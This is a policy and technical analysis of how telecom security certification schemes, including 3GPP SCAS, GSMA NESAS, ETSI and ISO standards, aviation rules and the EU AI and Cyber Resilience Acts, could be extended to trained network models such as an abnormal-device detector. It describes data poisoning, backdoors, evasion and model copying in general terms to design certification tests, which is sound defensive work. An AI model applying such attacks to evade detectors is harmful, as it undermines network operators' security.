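Operators cannot tell from a drift alarm alone whether the cause is an attack, a fault or a new tariff. Ericsson makes a similar point about training data for anomaly detection, where a strange record may be a real event or the work of an attacker, and recommends involving people who know the subject. A drift alarm should therefore not trigger retraining automatically. The FDA lists drift as a possible trigger for retraining, which is reasonable when patients or scanners have changed, but in a network an attacker could cause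 the drift deliberately. Retraining would then feed the model false data, as Al Atiiq and colleagues warned.

The operator has to act first, because it sees the data and knows what has changed in the network. It might find an explanation within a day, such as a water company having installed new meters. If it finds none, it can require an engineer's approval for every disconnection while it sends the evidence to the vendor. The vendor then decides whether to retrain the model or go back to an earlier one. If the test meters show that detection has fallen below the certified rate, the vendor should also have to tell whoever issued the certificate, so that other operators find out.

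Ericsson recommends keeping signed versions of a model so that developers can return to a good one, and also blocking updates that would install an old and possibly vulnerable one. These controls conflict when a vendor needs to restore an earlier model. The vendor can resolve this by reissuing that model as a new release, with a higher version number and a new signature. The product would still reject the old file if an intruder tried to install it.

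## How existing standards could be adapted

A NESAS laboratory can run an ML test only if the test is in a SCAS that the GSMA has adopted, and an auditor can check a control on model training only if the audit requirements include it. Extending the telecoms method to machine learning would therefore mean changing five sets of documents: the threat report TR 33.926, the general test catalogue TS 33.117 (or a new one beside it), the SCAS for each network function that runs a model, the NESAS audit requirements, and the rules for accrediting laboratories.

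### Adding ML threats to TR 33.926

The threat report has to change first, because GSMA's FS.50 requires SCAS writers to derive every requirement specific to a product class from a threat analysis. They must base that analysis on the technical specifications that define the class. This is difficult for the abnormal-device model, because 3GPP specifies the messages that enter and leave the NWDAF but not the model. For partly proprietary features, FS.50 calls for a general description. "A trained model that gives each device an abnormality score" would probably be enough, since poisoning and evasion can work against many designs.

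Under FS.50, writers must also check whether another standard already describes a threat before they write a new description. SA3 could borrow from ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2025), which describes poisoning, evasion, backdoors and reverse engineering, and covers security problems at each stage from data collection to upgrades. It also distinguishes attackers with full, partial and no knowledge of a system's internal design. An evasion test would have to specify which level of knowledge the attacker has.

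In the format that FS.50 recommends, the new entries might look like this:

| Threat name | Category | What the attacker does | Threatened asset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Tampering | Controls devices whose records enter the training data, and makes hijacked behaviour look normal | The training records and the model |
| Backdoor | Tampering | Alters the model during training or delivery so that a trigger changes its score | The model file |
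| Evasion | No good fit | Changes a hijacked device's behaviour until its score falls below the alarm level | The analytics results |
| Recovery of training data | Information disclosure | Queries the model to learn who was in the training data | Subscribers' records |
| Copying the model | Information disclosure | Collects scores and trains a second model on them | The model |

Evasion doesn't fit any of the report's six categories well. The hijacked meter's messages are genuine and unaltered, so the attack is neither spoofing nor tampering in the usual sense. Under FS.50, writers should try the existing categories before adding a new one, which may be justified here.

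SA3 could derive tests from these entries, but they would not bind any vendor and would miss some attackers. Someone who controls a few thousand meters probably falls within the range of skill and resources that writers following FS.50 assume. It is less clear whether a vendor's employee who changes labels before the product exists falls within that range, and a vendor who plants one of the undetectable backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues described probably exceeds the assumed skill. Vendor audits would have to deal with the last two threats.

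### The precedent of virtualised products

The next choice is whether to write one set of ML tests for all products or separate tests for each function. 3GPP has already made a similar choice for virtualised products, which are network functions that vendors deliver as software to run on an operator's shared servers. Vendors can virtualise many kinds of function, just as they can put a model in many kinds. 3GPP wrote a single threat report, TR 33.927, and a single catalogue, TS 33.527, for the type of virtualised product delivered without hardware.

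Most of TS 33.527 consists of references to TS 33.117. Clause after clause states that the general text applies, and the main omissions are checks on hardware. Only four test cases are new:

- **Integrity of packages and images.** The tester offers the system a genuine software package and an altered one, then does the same with the images from which the product starts. The system must refuse the altered versions.
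- **Trusted images.** The tester uploads a correctly signed package that contains an image with a wrong signature, and the system must refuse it.
- **Management connection.** The product must authenticate the software that manages it, check its permissions, encrypt the connection and log what it does.
- **Resources.** The tester changes the resources given to the product, such as its processing power. The product must notice that they no longer match its description and raise an alarm.

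The integrity and trusted image tests would work for models with few changes. The trusted image test is particularly useful because it would catch an unapproved model that someone had put into a genuine NWDAF release.

Other parts of TS 33.527 would be risky to copy. The management test does not apply when one vendor supplies both the product and the software that manages it. An ML catalogue with a similar exemption would excuse any vendor that trains, delivers and runs its own model.

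The rule on tools would also need to change. TS 33.527 lets a laboratory depart from the written steps if it uses a suitable tool that other testers can obtain and shows that its test is at least as broad as the original. This works when the tool only records messages, since any good recorder should give the same result. But the result of an evasion test depends on how well the search program finds weaknesses, so a laboratory with a newer program might fail a model that another laboratory had passed. An ML catalogue could name a program that laboratories must use in every test, and let them report results from newer programs separately until SA3 adopts one of them.

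### A common catalogue with values for each function

Separate ML tests for each function would be hard to maintain. If ten functions each had their own evasion test, SA3 would have to revise ten documents whenever researchers published a better attack. Under FS.50, writers should avoid duplicating test cases, and SA3 already struggles to keep its documents up to date. 3GPP's *Meeting Report for TSG SA WG3 meeting* (2025), on the November meeting in Dallas, records that the GSMA had asked for improvements to the existing SCAS documents. NTT Docomo expected perhaps a hundred change requests, and the chair proposed a separate two-day online meeting for them.

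But a single catalogue cannot set the pass mark for every model, because models fail and can be attacked in different ways. The abnormal-device model can miss an abnormal meter or raise a false alarm, while an error in CSI feedback distorts the estimate of the radio channel. An attacker would change a meter's traffic in the first case and transmit a radio signal in the second.

SA3 could solve this by putting the methods in a common catalogue and the values in each function's SCAS. For the NWDAF, the division might be as follows:

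| Subject | Method in the common catalogue | Values in TS 33.521 |
|---|---|---|
| Model file | Offer the product altered, unsigned and outdated files | Every file that affects the score, including the scaling settings |
| Data sources | Send too many records from one source and count how many enter the training set | The maximum number of records per device |
| Detection | The formula, the confidence level and the log of earlier attempts | 95% of hijacked devices flagged, and at most 0.1% of normal ones |
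| Evasion | The search program and the check that it works on a reference detector | 100 traffic patterns per device, and the changes the attacker may make |
| Leaks of training data | Guess which members of a mixed group were in the training data | Members are devices, not single records |

The common part would be better in a new catalogue than in TS 33.117. Laboratories use TS 33.117 for all kinds of products, so each ML test added to it would need a condition excluding products without a model. SA3 could also revise a separate catalogue as attacks improve without changing TS 33.117, on which the other SCAS documents depend. FS.50 requires every SCAS except TS 33.117 to apply to a particular function or group of functions. The new catalogue would meet this requirement because "functions that use a trained model" is such a group.

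SA3 might take a long time to write the catalogue. It created the outline of TS 33.527 in February 2022 and merged the first eleven approved contributions a year later. But under FS.50, the GSMA or another recognised standards body can also write a SCAS, which the NESAS Group then assesses for adoption. ETSI's committee on securing AI is a plausible candidate, though it would need help from people who know the network functions.

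Even a good catalogue would leave gaps. If a function's own SCAS had no values for detection and evasion, the laboratory would run only the file and access tests on its model, and a buyer might wrongly conclude that the laboratory had also tested the model's behaviour. The evaluation report should therefore list the ML tests that the laboratory did not run. No catalogue could rule out a backdoor. 3GPP also states in TS 33.527 that SCAS testing does not cover security in operation, so it does not cover drift or an operator's own tuning.

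### Changing the audits and the laboratories

Under the GSMA's scheme, a vendor that fails one requirement fails the whole audit, and its products cannot go to the laboratory. If ML requirements were added to the audit, a vendor's base stations could be held back because its audited process had no rules for a kind of model they don't contain. The GSMA could avoid this by putting the ML requirements in a module that applies only to product lines with trained models.

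An audit is valid for two years, and a vendor that retrains monthly would release 24 models in that time. To link each model to the audited process, the vendor could add the model's training record to the evidence that the laboratory already evaluates before testing. The audit would still not reveal poisoned data that the vendor had unknowingly collected from an operator, and it would not cover tuning done by operators themselves.

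The laboratories need new skills too. NESAS laboratories follow ISO/IEC 17025, a general standard under which they should already compare results with other laboratories where possible. The GSMA could send every laboratory the same ten models, some with planted weaknesses, and see which weaknesses each one finds. The laboratories should all use the same test records, because different random samples can give different results. If two competent laboratories each tested a model with a true detection rate of 97% on their own random sample of 400 hijacked devices, chance alone could make their measured rates differ by up to about 2.4 percentage points in 95% of such comparisons.

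ML testing should be a separate item in a laboratory's accreditation. The GSMA lists only four authorised laboratories, and requiring all of them to have statisticians and specialists in attacks on models could reduce the number that test base stations.

TS 33.527 lets a laboratory's staff test a product at the vendor's own laboratory when theirs lacks the right equipment. This would be a problem for the abnormal-device model, because the staff would have to take the sealed test records to the vendor, which must never see them. The GSMA would have to forbid ML tests at vendors' laboratories or replace the records afterwards.

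### Common Criteria

Common Criteria, published as ISO/IEC 15408, could in principle cover a model without any change to the standard. Its nearest equivalent to a SCAS is a protection profile, which sets security requirements for a class of product. Profile authors can define new requirements when the standard lists none that fit, so they could write a profile for abnormal-device detectors.

Its main advantage is that it tests products against attackers up to a stated level of strength. Evaluators look for weaknesses themselves and try to exploit them, and they rate each attack by the time, expertise, equipment, access and knowledge of the product that it needs. The draft evasion test limits an attacker to 100 traffic patterns per device, and such a rating could help SA3 justify that number or choose a better one.

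The pass rule is a problem, though. A product normally passes if the evaluators find no weakness that an attacker of the stated strength could exploit. But a model that catches 95% of hijacked devices misses one in twenty, so an attacker who tries twenty random patterns can expect one to get through. Under a strict reading, almost every detector would fail. A profile would have to define a weakness as a failure rate above some limit, which would require the same statistics as a SCAS.

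According to *Who Needs Trust for 5G?* (Mitchell, 2020), 3GPP and the GSMA developed their own method because Common Criteria certification can be expensive and slow, and countries do not always recognise each other's certificates. Monthly retraining would make the expense and delay worse. The current structure of Common Criteria dates from its 2022 edition, and the standard has no general test for trained models.

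### ETSI's baseline for AI security

ETSI published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025 and adopted it as a European standard, EN 304 223, that December. Its thirteen principles range from staff training to the disposal of old models, with provisions addressed to developers, operators and the people who control data.

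Some provisions would make good SCAS requirements. For example, developers must publish fingerprints of the model components they supply to others, and a laboratory can check these in minutes. Others are too general. One requires developers to ensure that systems are "designed and implemented to withstand adversarial AI attacks", but the standard does not specify which attacks, how strong they are or how often the system may fail. Under the GSMA's rules, SA3 could not use this provision as a requirement, because two laboratories could reasonably disagree about whether a product met it.

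Operators choose their controls partly by cost and risk tolerance, so two could follow the ETSI standard and still protect the same model very differently. The standard recommends but does not require that developers treat a major update as a new version and test it again. It also does not make clear whether a monthly retraining counts as major.

A companion document, TS 104 216, is meant to explain how to assess a system against the baseline. In January 2026, Wired-Gov, a British government news service, described it as still in development. If it contains precise tests, it could supply much of the common ML catalogue, though SA3 would still have to set the values for each network function.

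Other ETSI documents would help with parts of the problem. Its 2025 report on testing ML systems, TR 103 910, describes test methods and quality criteria, but as a technical report it sets no binding requirements. TS 104 008, which ETSI (2026) published in January, is relevant to retraining. It defines continuous auditing, which, according to the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, replaces one-off audits with continuous assessment. SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases standard on Securing AI computing platforms* (2026) reports the release of TS 104 033, which sets security requirements for the computers that train and run models, though these requirements would not stop a model from learning from poisoned records.

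Another European standard, EN 18282, is still a draft. The British Standards Institution released it for comment in May 2026 as *Artificial intelligence — Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*.

### ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 27090 and AIC4

A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, has a system for managing AI, with assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and regular reviews. The certificate does not show that any particular model works. A vendor could follow its procedures and still ship a model for detecting abnormal devices that misses half the hijacked meters, if its own targets allowed it. The standard is closest to the NESAS audit, and the GSMA could accept parts of a vendor's ISO/IEC 42001 certification as evidence instead of auditing the same records again.

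ISO/IEC 27090, a draft international standard in 2025, deals directly with security threats to AI systems, including poisoning and evasion. It is guidance and sets no requirements that a product could pass or fail, which limits its use in certification more than its draft status does. SA3 could use it as another source of threats for TR 33.926.

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security published AIC4, a catalogue of criteria for cloud AI services, in 2021. The criteria cover subjects such as security, robustness, performance and data quality. An independent auditor checks whether the provider has suitable controls, and can also report on how well they worked over several months. The provider may replace the model several times in that period, so AIC4 is better suited to models that are retrained than a test of one release is. But the provider sets its own performance targets, so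 two services that meet AIC4 may have very different error rates. AIC4 would be most useful to an operator that buys its abnormal-device detection as an online service and never holds the model file.

| Standard | Product or organisation | Test cases | Pass marks | Retraining | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) | Product | General methods, with details for each product class | No exploitable weakness at a stated attacker strength | Maintenance for minor changes, evaluation for major ones | 2022 edition |
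| EN 304 223 | Both | None | None | New tests recommended after major updates | Adopted December 2025; conformity document in development in January 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisation | None | None | Left to the organisation's own procedures | Published December 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Guidance for organisations | None | None | Guidance only | Draft international standard in 2025 |
| AIC4 | A service and its provider's controls | Audit criteria | Set by the provider | An audit can cover a period with several models | Published 2021 |

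None of these standards has a test that a laboratory could run on the abnormal-device model without first writing most of it.

### Why aviation's software rules missed learned behaviour

Aircraft makers have long certified software, and they too found that their rules did not fit trained models. The main standard for onboard software is DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C. Engineers must trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it, and the code back to a requirement. Testers also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that their tests have run. Code that no test has run may indicate a missing test or a function that is not in the requirements.

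Both methods fail with a neural network. Engineers cannot trace a requirement to particular numbers inside the model, and coverage becomes meaningless because every input passes through the whole network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can give 100% coverage. If the abnormal-device model were a neural network, one night's record from one water meter could give full coverage and reveal almost nothing about how the model treats other devices.

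In 2019 the standards bodies SAE International, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe, set up a joint committee on AI in aviation. Its gap analysis, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, examined why engineers could not rely on existing aviation standards for AI. The committee then began a new standard, called ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE.

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) leaves the old software and hardware rules in place and adds a layer for machine learning. Its basic unit is the "ML constituent", defined as one or more models with the data processing needed to run them. SA3 could usefully copy this definition because it would bring the scaling settings into the target of certification, as the results of Manca and colleagues suggest it should.

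### What aviation asks of data and training

*Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) describes the steps in the draft standard. Engineers first define the operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the system must work. From this they derive the domain of the ML constituent, and then the dataset. They then train a model to meet the constituent's requirements, write a precise description of it, and implement that description on the aircraft's hardware.

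For the abnormal-device model, the domain might be fixed water meters of five named types, in towns and the countryside, that register between one and ten times a night. This would help operators as well as laboratories. An operator that installed meters reporting every hour would know they were outside the certified conditions without waiting for a drift alarm.

The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, has published its own objectives for machine learning, which share the draft standard's main concepts. The following table applies some of these objectives to telecoms.

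| Subject | What EASA asks for | Equivalent for the abnormal-device model |
|---|---|---|
| Data requirements | Complete and representative data of traceable origin | Records from every type of meter and level of coverage in the domain |
| Test data | Coverage of the whole domain | Rural meters in the test set as well as the training set |
| Training tools | Identified hardware and software, with qualified tools if the applicant relies on them as evidence | Exact versions in the training record |
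| New data | A measurable limit on how much performance may fall | A detection rate for networks outside the training data |
| Conversion | Evidence that moving the model to its final platform does not degrade it | Matching scores before and after conversion |
| New platform | An analysis of which earlier evidence still holds | A check before the operator changes its servers |

*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) examines ways to measure whether data are representative. One is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two sets of shares:

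*D* = Σ *p* × ln(*p* / *q*)

Here *p* is a category's share in the domain and *q* is its share in the dataset. Suppose 20% of an operator's meters are rural, but only 1% of those in the training set are. Then *D* = 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.99) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.01), or about 0.43. If 22% of the meters in the training set were rural, *D* would be about 0.001. A specification could set a maximum *D* for each important property, and any laboratory could repeat the calculation.

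The requirement on conversion fills a gap in the audit of training. Vendors often train a model with one set of software and run it with another, which changes the file and therefore its fingerprint. An auditor could retrain the model perfectly and still not get a file that matches the one in the network. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) proposes that aircraft engineers describe the trained model's mathematics in a form that doesn't depend on the training software, then show that the final implementation carries out the same operations. A telecoms laboratory could also compare the original and converted models' scores on the same records, as it would after a software patch.

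Regulators disagree about how much assurance such controls provide. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is concerned that the draft standard emphasises the development process over the finished model. The agency wants evidence about the model itself, including its expected error, the confidence in that figure and its sensitivity to small changes in the input. NESAS already combines an audit of the vendor with tests of the product, so telecoms could use both approaches.

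In a real case, the FAA and Collins Aerospace also agreed on what evidence would satisfy the existing rules for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The network replaced an algorithm that needed much more computing. This was a favourable case for certification because pilots could ignore the advice. It also helped that the old algorithm presumably supplied correct answers for checking the network, whereas no such algorithm exists for hijacked meters.

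The joint standard, ED-324, is behind schedule. As of 2024, its first public version was due in the second quarter of 2025. By August 2025 the target had moved to June 2026, and the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from SAE's first ballot. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. The first edition will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It also excludes the two most critical classes of aircraft function.

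### What does not carry over from aviation

The first edition also excludes information security, which the committee is covering in a separate report. EUROCAE also lists that report as a draft due at the end of 2026. The omission is understandable in a safety standard, but SA3 could copy all the requirements on data and still not address attacks.

A check that a dataset is representative can miss an attacker's changes. If an attacker relabels 500 hijacked meters as normal, the input values stay the same, and so does the divergence between the dataset and the domain. If an attacker slowly increases the traffic of real meters, a perfectly representative dataset would have to include the extra traffic, because it exists in the network. The vendor would have to know that the meters were hijacked before it could decide to leave them out.

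Safety engineers can also reduce risk by combining parts that fail independently. If two sensors each miss an obstacle one time in 1,000, and their errors are unrelated, both will miss it about one time in a million. Two models that detect abnormal devices don't offer the same protection against an attacker, who can keep changing a meter's behaviour until it evades both. Gajjar and colleagues transferred attacks from copied models to the original, which suggests that one change may well fool both detectors.

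Aviation's approach of fixing the model and carefully analysing every change is too slow for security. It suits aircraft because hazards such as weather do not adapt to exploit the model's errors. The update plans that the FDA approves in advance for medical devices are a better basis for a model that has to keep up with attackers.

### The nearest standard for each missing piece

Two narrower standards fill gaps that the others leave. The proposed ISO/IEC 26741, *Framework for describing AI systems as object of conformity assessment*, would provide a general way to describe an AI system for assessment, which could help define the target of certification. ISO/IEC 24029-2 gives a method for using mathematical proof to assess the robustness of neural networks. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists it among the published AI standards.

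| Missing piece | Nearest standard | What telecoms would still have to add |
|---|---|---|
| ML threats for TR 33.926 | ETSI TR 104 221 | Assets and attackers for each network function |
| Description of the certified system | ISO/IEC 26741 (proposal); ARP6983/ED-324 (draft) | The alarm score and the sources of live data |
| Integrity of the model file | 3GPP TS 33.527 | Scaling settings and a test with outdated models |
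| Origin of the training data | EN 304 223 | A way to check the labels |
| Representative training data | ARP6983/ED-324 (draft), with EASA's objectives | Protection against poisoned records |
| Resistance to poisoning | ETSI TR 103 910, for general test methods | A planted-record test with limits for each class and source |
| Detection rate and false alarms | ARP6983/ED-324 (draft) | Pass marks, sample sizes and sealed records |
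| Resistance to evasion | Common Criteria, for rating attackers | A search program and an acceptable failure rate |
| Provable robustness | ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Ranges that reflect what a device can change |
| Leaks of training data | EN 304 223, as a recommendation to evaluate outputs | A test and a limit |
| Controls on training | ISO/IEC 42001 and the NESAS audit | Retraining from the record as an audit check |
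| Match between trained and installed model | ARP6983/ED-324 (draft) | A permitted difference in scores |
| Security of the computing platform | ETSI TS 104 033 | Adoption by the GSMA |
| Approval of retrained models | ETSI TS 104 008 | A permitted range of changes and tests against attackers |
| Competence of laboratories | ISO/IEC 17025 | Comparisons using models with planted weaknesses |
| Absence of backdoors | None | A test may not be possible, so the controls on training have to carry most of the weight |

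## Who would issue certificates, and under which laws

NESAS does not certify products, so if the abnormal-device model passed the draft evasion test, the vendor would have a laboratory report but no certificate. *NESAS Update* (Leadbeater, 2023), a conference presentation, listed certification among the planned additions to the scheme.

### The roles in a scheme

| Role | Task | Who does it in telecoms now | What is missing for ML |
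|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme owner | Sets the rules and contracts with the other parties | GSMA | Requirements for trained models |
| Auditor | Examines how the vendor develops products | atsec and NCC Group | Rules for auditing the training of models |
| Accreditation body | Assesses whether a laboratory is competent | National bodies that apply ISO/IEC 17025 | Criteria for judging an ML laboratory |
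| Laboratory | Tests the product | Four authorised laboratories in November 2025 | Adopted ML tests, and proof of skill in running them |
| Certifier | Reviews the report and issues the certificate | Nobody in NESAS; government agencies in Germany and India | Results on which to base a certificate |
| Market supervisor | Checks products on sale and can order their withdrawal | Nobody in NESAS; EU national authorities from December 2027 | Access to a laboratory that can repeat ML tests |

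These firms and agencies may already employ people who understand machine learning, but NESAS does not require this expertise or check for it. An accreditation body would first need assessors who can tell a good evasion test from a bad one.

Hiring from outside telecoms may be difficult, at least in Europe. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) acknowledges that most of the leading organisations that evaluate AI models before release are outside the EU. These organisations mainly study large general-purpose models, so they would also have to learn how mobile networks work.

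Telecoms could copy how EU law records such skills. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act, lists codes for the kinds of AI that an assessment body is competent to examine. One code covers machine learning on structured data, which would fit the abnormal-device model, and another includes AI agents. A NESAS laboratory could be competent in the first but not the second.

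### Access to models and data

The draft evasion test requires only the model's scores, but stronger attacks require its internal numbers. The vendor could keep the model on its own computers and let the laboratory send queries, but the laboratory could not be sure that it was testing the model on sale. The vendor could instead install the model on a sealed computer at the laboratory, where testers could check the model's fingerprint and run approved programs without copying the model.

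A vendor that bought its model from another company may have no right to show it to a laboratory. For high-risk systems, a legal category with extra duties, the amended AI Act requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of most free, open-source components are exempt. NESAS could require a similar agreement before it accepts a product for ML testing.

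Operators' data is harder to share because it describes subscribers' movements and habits. An operator would need a legal basis for giving it to a laboratory, possibly in another country. The European Parliament and Council added a legal basis for using sensitive personal data to detect bias in AI systems, but that basis does not cover security tests. Laboratories could instead generate traffic with their own devices, which would avoid most of the privacy problem but make the tests less realistic. They could also run the tests on the operator's premises, but a second laboratory might then be unable to repeat them.

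### When the vendor pays the laboratory

The vendor chooses and pays its NESAS laboratory, so the laboratory has a commercial reason to keep the vendor happy. Leadbeater describes two safeguards against this. The GSMA has its own contracts with auditors and laboratories, and in 2023 it clarified that laboratories must be independent. Independent laboratories still have an incentive to please vendors, however, because they want repeat business.

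This conflict matters more for ML tests than for conventional ones. A laboratory has little discretion in deciding whether a captured message is encrypted, but when it tests a model, it may influence the result by choosing which records to use, how hard to search for weaknesses and whether to report earlier failures. Fixed rules can limit that discretion, but somebody has to check that the laboratory followed them.

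Under the amended AI Act, the Commission directly supervises certain high-risk systems and is responsible for any outside assessment they need. It assigns the work to an approved assessment body. The provider pays that body, but the body acts for the Commission, which can withdraw the work immediately if the body performs it badly. The GSMA or a national agency could likewise assign laboratories to vendors, though this would achieve little at first because so few laboratories can test analytics products.

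### The cost to small vendors

Vendors and laboratories agree on fees in private contracts, so costs are hard to compare. Suppose a laboratory charges €1,500 a day, and the vendor retrains its model monthly under a pre-approved plan. If the first full evaluation took 40 days, the plan review 20 and the monthly tests 12 in total, the vendor would pay €108,000 in the first year. Repeating the full evaluation every month would take 480 days and cost €720,000.

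These costs barely depend on how many copies the vendor sells. The €108,000 would be about 11% of revenue for a vendor with sales of €1 million, but 0.1% for one with sales of €100 million. The vendor would also have to pay its own staff to prepare the evidence.

The GSMA or a public agency could reduce the burden by paying for the shared parts, such as the sealed records and the search program. The amended AI Act lets small companies submit simplified technical documents for high-risk systems. Simplifying the documents is safer than simplifying the evasion test, because a small vendor's product faces the same attacks as a large vendor's.

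### When the AI Act applies

Article 15 of the AI Act is the EU's most direct rule on attacks against trained models. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. It specifies no detection rate or attack strength, so a laboratory could not use it directly as a pass-or-fail test.

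The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). They postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including Article 15:

| Kind of high-risk system | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, including safety components of critical digital infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
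| AI in products under EU safety laws | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The abnormal-device model is probably not high-risk. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) summarises draft guidelines that the Commission put out for consultation until 23 June 2026. Under these guidelines, AI in critical digital infrastructure is high-risk only if it is a safety component, manages or operates the infrastructure, and is used by an organisation that a government has designated as a critical entity. A safety component must directly protect the infrastructure from physical harm.

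A recital in the AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity from the high-risk category. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples, applies this exclusion to a system that monitors an electricity grid's communications for unusual traffic and alerts security staff. That system closely resembles the abnormal-device model. Network optimisation and load prediction are also not high-risk, but a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre is.

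Whether a system is high-risk depends more on its intended purpose than on its technique. For example, a system that looks for anomalies in electricity grid data to support decisions about load or shutdowns is high-risk. It could use the same kind of model as the cybersecurity monitor.

The law is less clear about a model that can disconnect devices. If it mistakenly cut off thousands of medical alarms, people could die. The amended Act treats AI as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, so a lawyer could argue that this model qualifies despite the recital. The draft guidelines suggest that it doesn't, because it does not protect the physical network. A footnote in the European Commission's Action Plan describes AI systems used in critical infrastructure as high-risk without mentioning these limits, but the plan is a policy paper and doesn't extend the law.

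The amendments also largely prevent models in base stations from qualifying under the radio equipment rules in EU safety laws. A product does not qualify if it needs an outside assessment only because of radio spectrum or interference risks that do not affect health and safety.

Even if the model were classed as high-risk because it is part of digital infrastructure, the vendor would normally assess it without an outside body. The list of codes for assessment bodies covers AI in regulated products and biometric systems but has no code for critical infrastructure.

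One provision in Article 43 of the Act would still be a useful model for telecoms. It lets the provider of a high-risk system that continues to learn define future changes at the first assessment, and those changes then do not trigger a new assessment. The FDA's change control plans work in a similar way.

### What a certificate would prove under Article 42

Article 42 of the EU AI Act lets the provider of a high-risk system use a cybersecurity certificate as evidence that the system meets Article 15. The certificate must come from a scheme under the EU Cybersecurity Act whose references appear in the EU's Official Journal. According to the European Commission's *Article 42*, the resulting presumption of compliance applies only to the extent that the certificate covers those requirements.

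A certificate based on today's SCAS documents could support a claim about access control or encrypted connections, but not about poisoning or evasion, because the laboratory would not have tested for those attacks.

The amendments also added a link to the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for hardware and software. A high-risk system that meets certain conditions in that law counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. One of those conditions is that the manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity covering the level of protection Article 15 requires, so the link does not create a test for poisoning.

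### The Cyber Resilience Act and its standards

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) applies in full from 11 December 2027. Unlike the AI Act's high-risk rules, it will almost certainly cover an NWDAF sold in the EU, whether or not the product contains a model. Manufacturers must design products securely, fix vulnerabilities and declare that their products comply.

Whether a manufacturer needs an outside assessment depends on the product's main function. Manufacturers can assess most products themselves. For network management systems, and for systems that collect and analyse security events, they can do so only if they follow approved standards or use a suitable certification scheme. Intrusion detection systems need an outside assessment or a suitable certificate. An NWDAF may fall outside these three categories because its main function is general network analytics, but its model for detecting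 abnormal devices could count as an intrusion detection system if sold separately.

The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* reports that the first standard came out on 18 November 2026 and that more than 30 others are in preparation. The published standard sets general principles for managing a product's security from design to the end of its use.

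*ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (Poireault, 2026) lists the product categories covered by draft standards released in August 2026. ETSI expected to have final versions by December. The categories include routers, firewalls, network management systems and security event systems, but there is no separate category for AI or 5G core functions. Several drafts require secure default settings, updates after sale and a list of software components, all of which would help protect the software around a model.

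The CRA may also discourage vendors from testing their models. It bars products with known exploitable vulnerabilities from being placed on the market, and it defines a vulnerability broadly as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. A model could pass the draft evasion test while missing up to 370 of 2,000 adapted devices. On a strict reading, a vendor that ran the test would then know of an exploitable vulnerability, while a vendor that never ran it would not. Regulators could remove this incentive by stating that a detector's measured error rate, within an agreed limit, is not in itself a vulnerability.

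In its Action Plan, the Commission refers companies to the AI Act for protection against poisoning and adversarial attacks. The Act names these attacks but probably does not apply to the abnormal-device model. That model probably falls under the CRA, which has no specific test for such attacks.

### The planned EU 5G certificate

The Cybersecurity Act of 2019 created a framework for EU-wide certification. The Commission asks ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to prepare a scheme, then adopts it by a separate legal act. The first scheme in operation, EUCC, is based on Common Criteria. A vendor could use it for an NWDAF, but the evaluators would test the model's behaviour only if the vendor included it in the security claims.

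The planned 5G scheme would suit telecoms products better. ENISA's *Securing EU's Vision on 5G* announced that the scheme would build on existing ones, and a working group began in late 2021. ENISA says the scheme's scope includes selected network equipment, the management of subscriber identities, remote SIM provisioning, authentication and connectivity services, but it lists no use case for analytics or machine learning. The group's first work stream had fifteen members: four from equipment makers, five from operators and six from laboratories, certifiers and consultancies.

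By October 2023, five years after the working group began, the EU scheme was still only planned, and NESAS was a candidate basis for it. The EU planned to cite ETSI publications instead of GSMA documents, so the GSMA was preparing to publish its rules through ETSI. Leadbeater listed evaluating products with frequent releases as one future improvement to NESAS, which would help with products that are retrained monthly.

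A finished scheme would have commercial value. Under Article 27 of the CRA (reproduced by Springlex, 2024), a product with a suitable EU certificate at the "substantial" level or higher does not need a separate outside assessment for the requirements that the certificate covers.

On 20 January 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the Cybersecurity Act. Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 Changes to the EU cybersecurity certification framework* (2026) explains that certification would cover only technical risks and would stay voluntary unless EU or national law required it. Governments had argued over whether a cloud certification scheme should cover other risks too, and the scheme's final draft was still pending. The proposal deals with risky suppliers under separate supply-chain rules.

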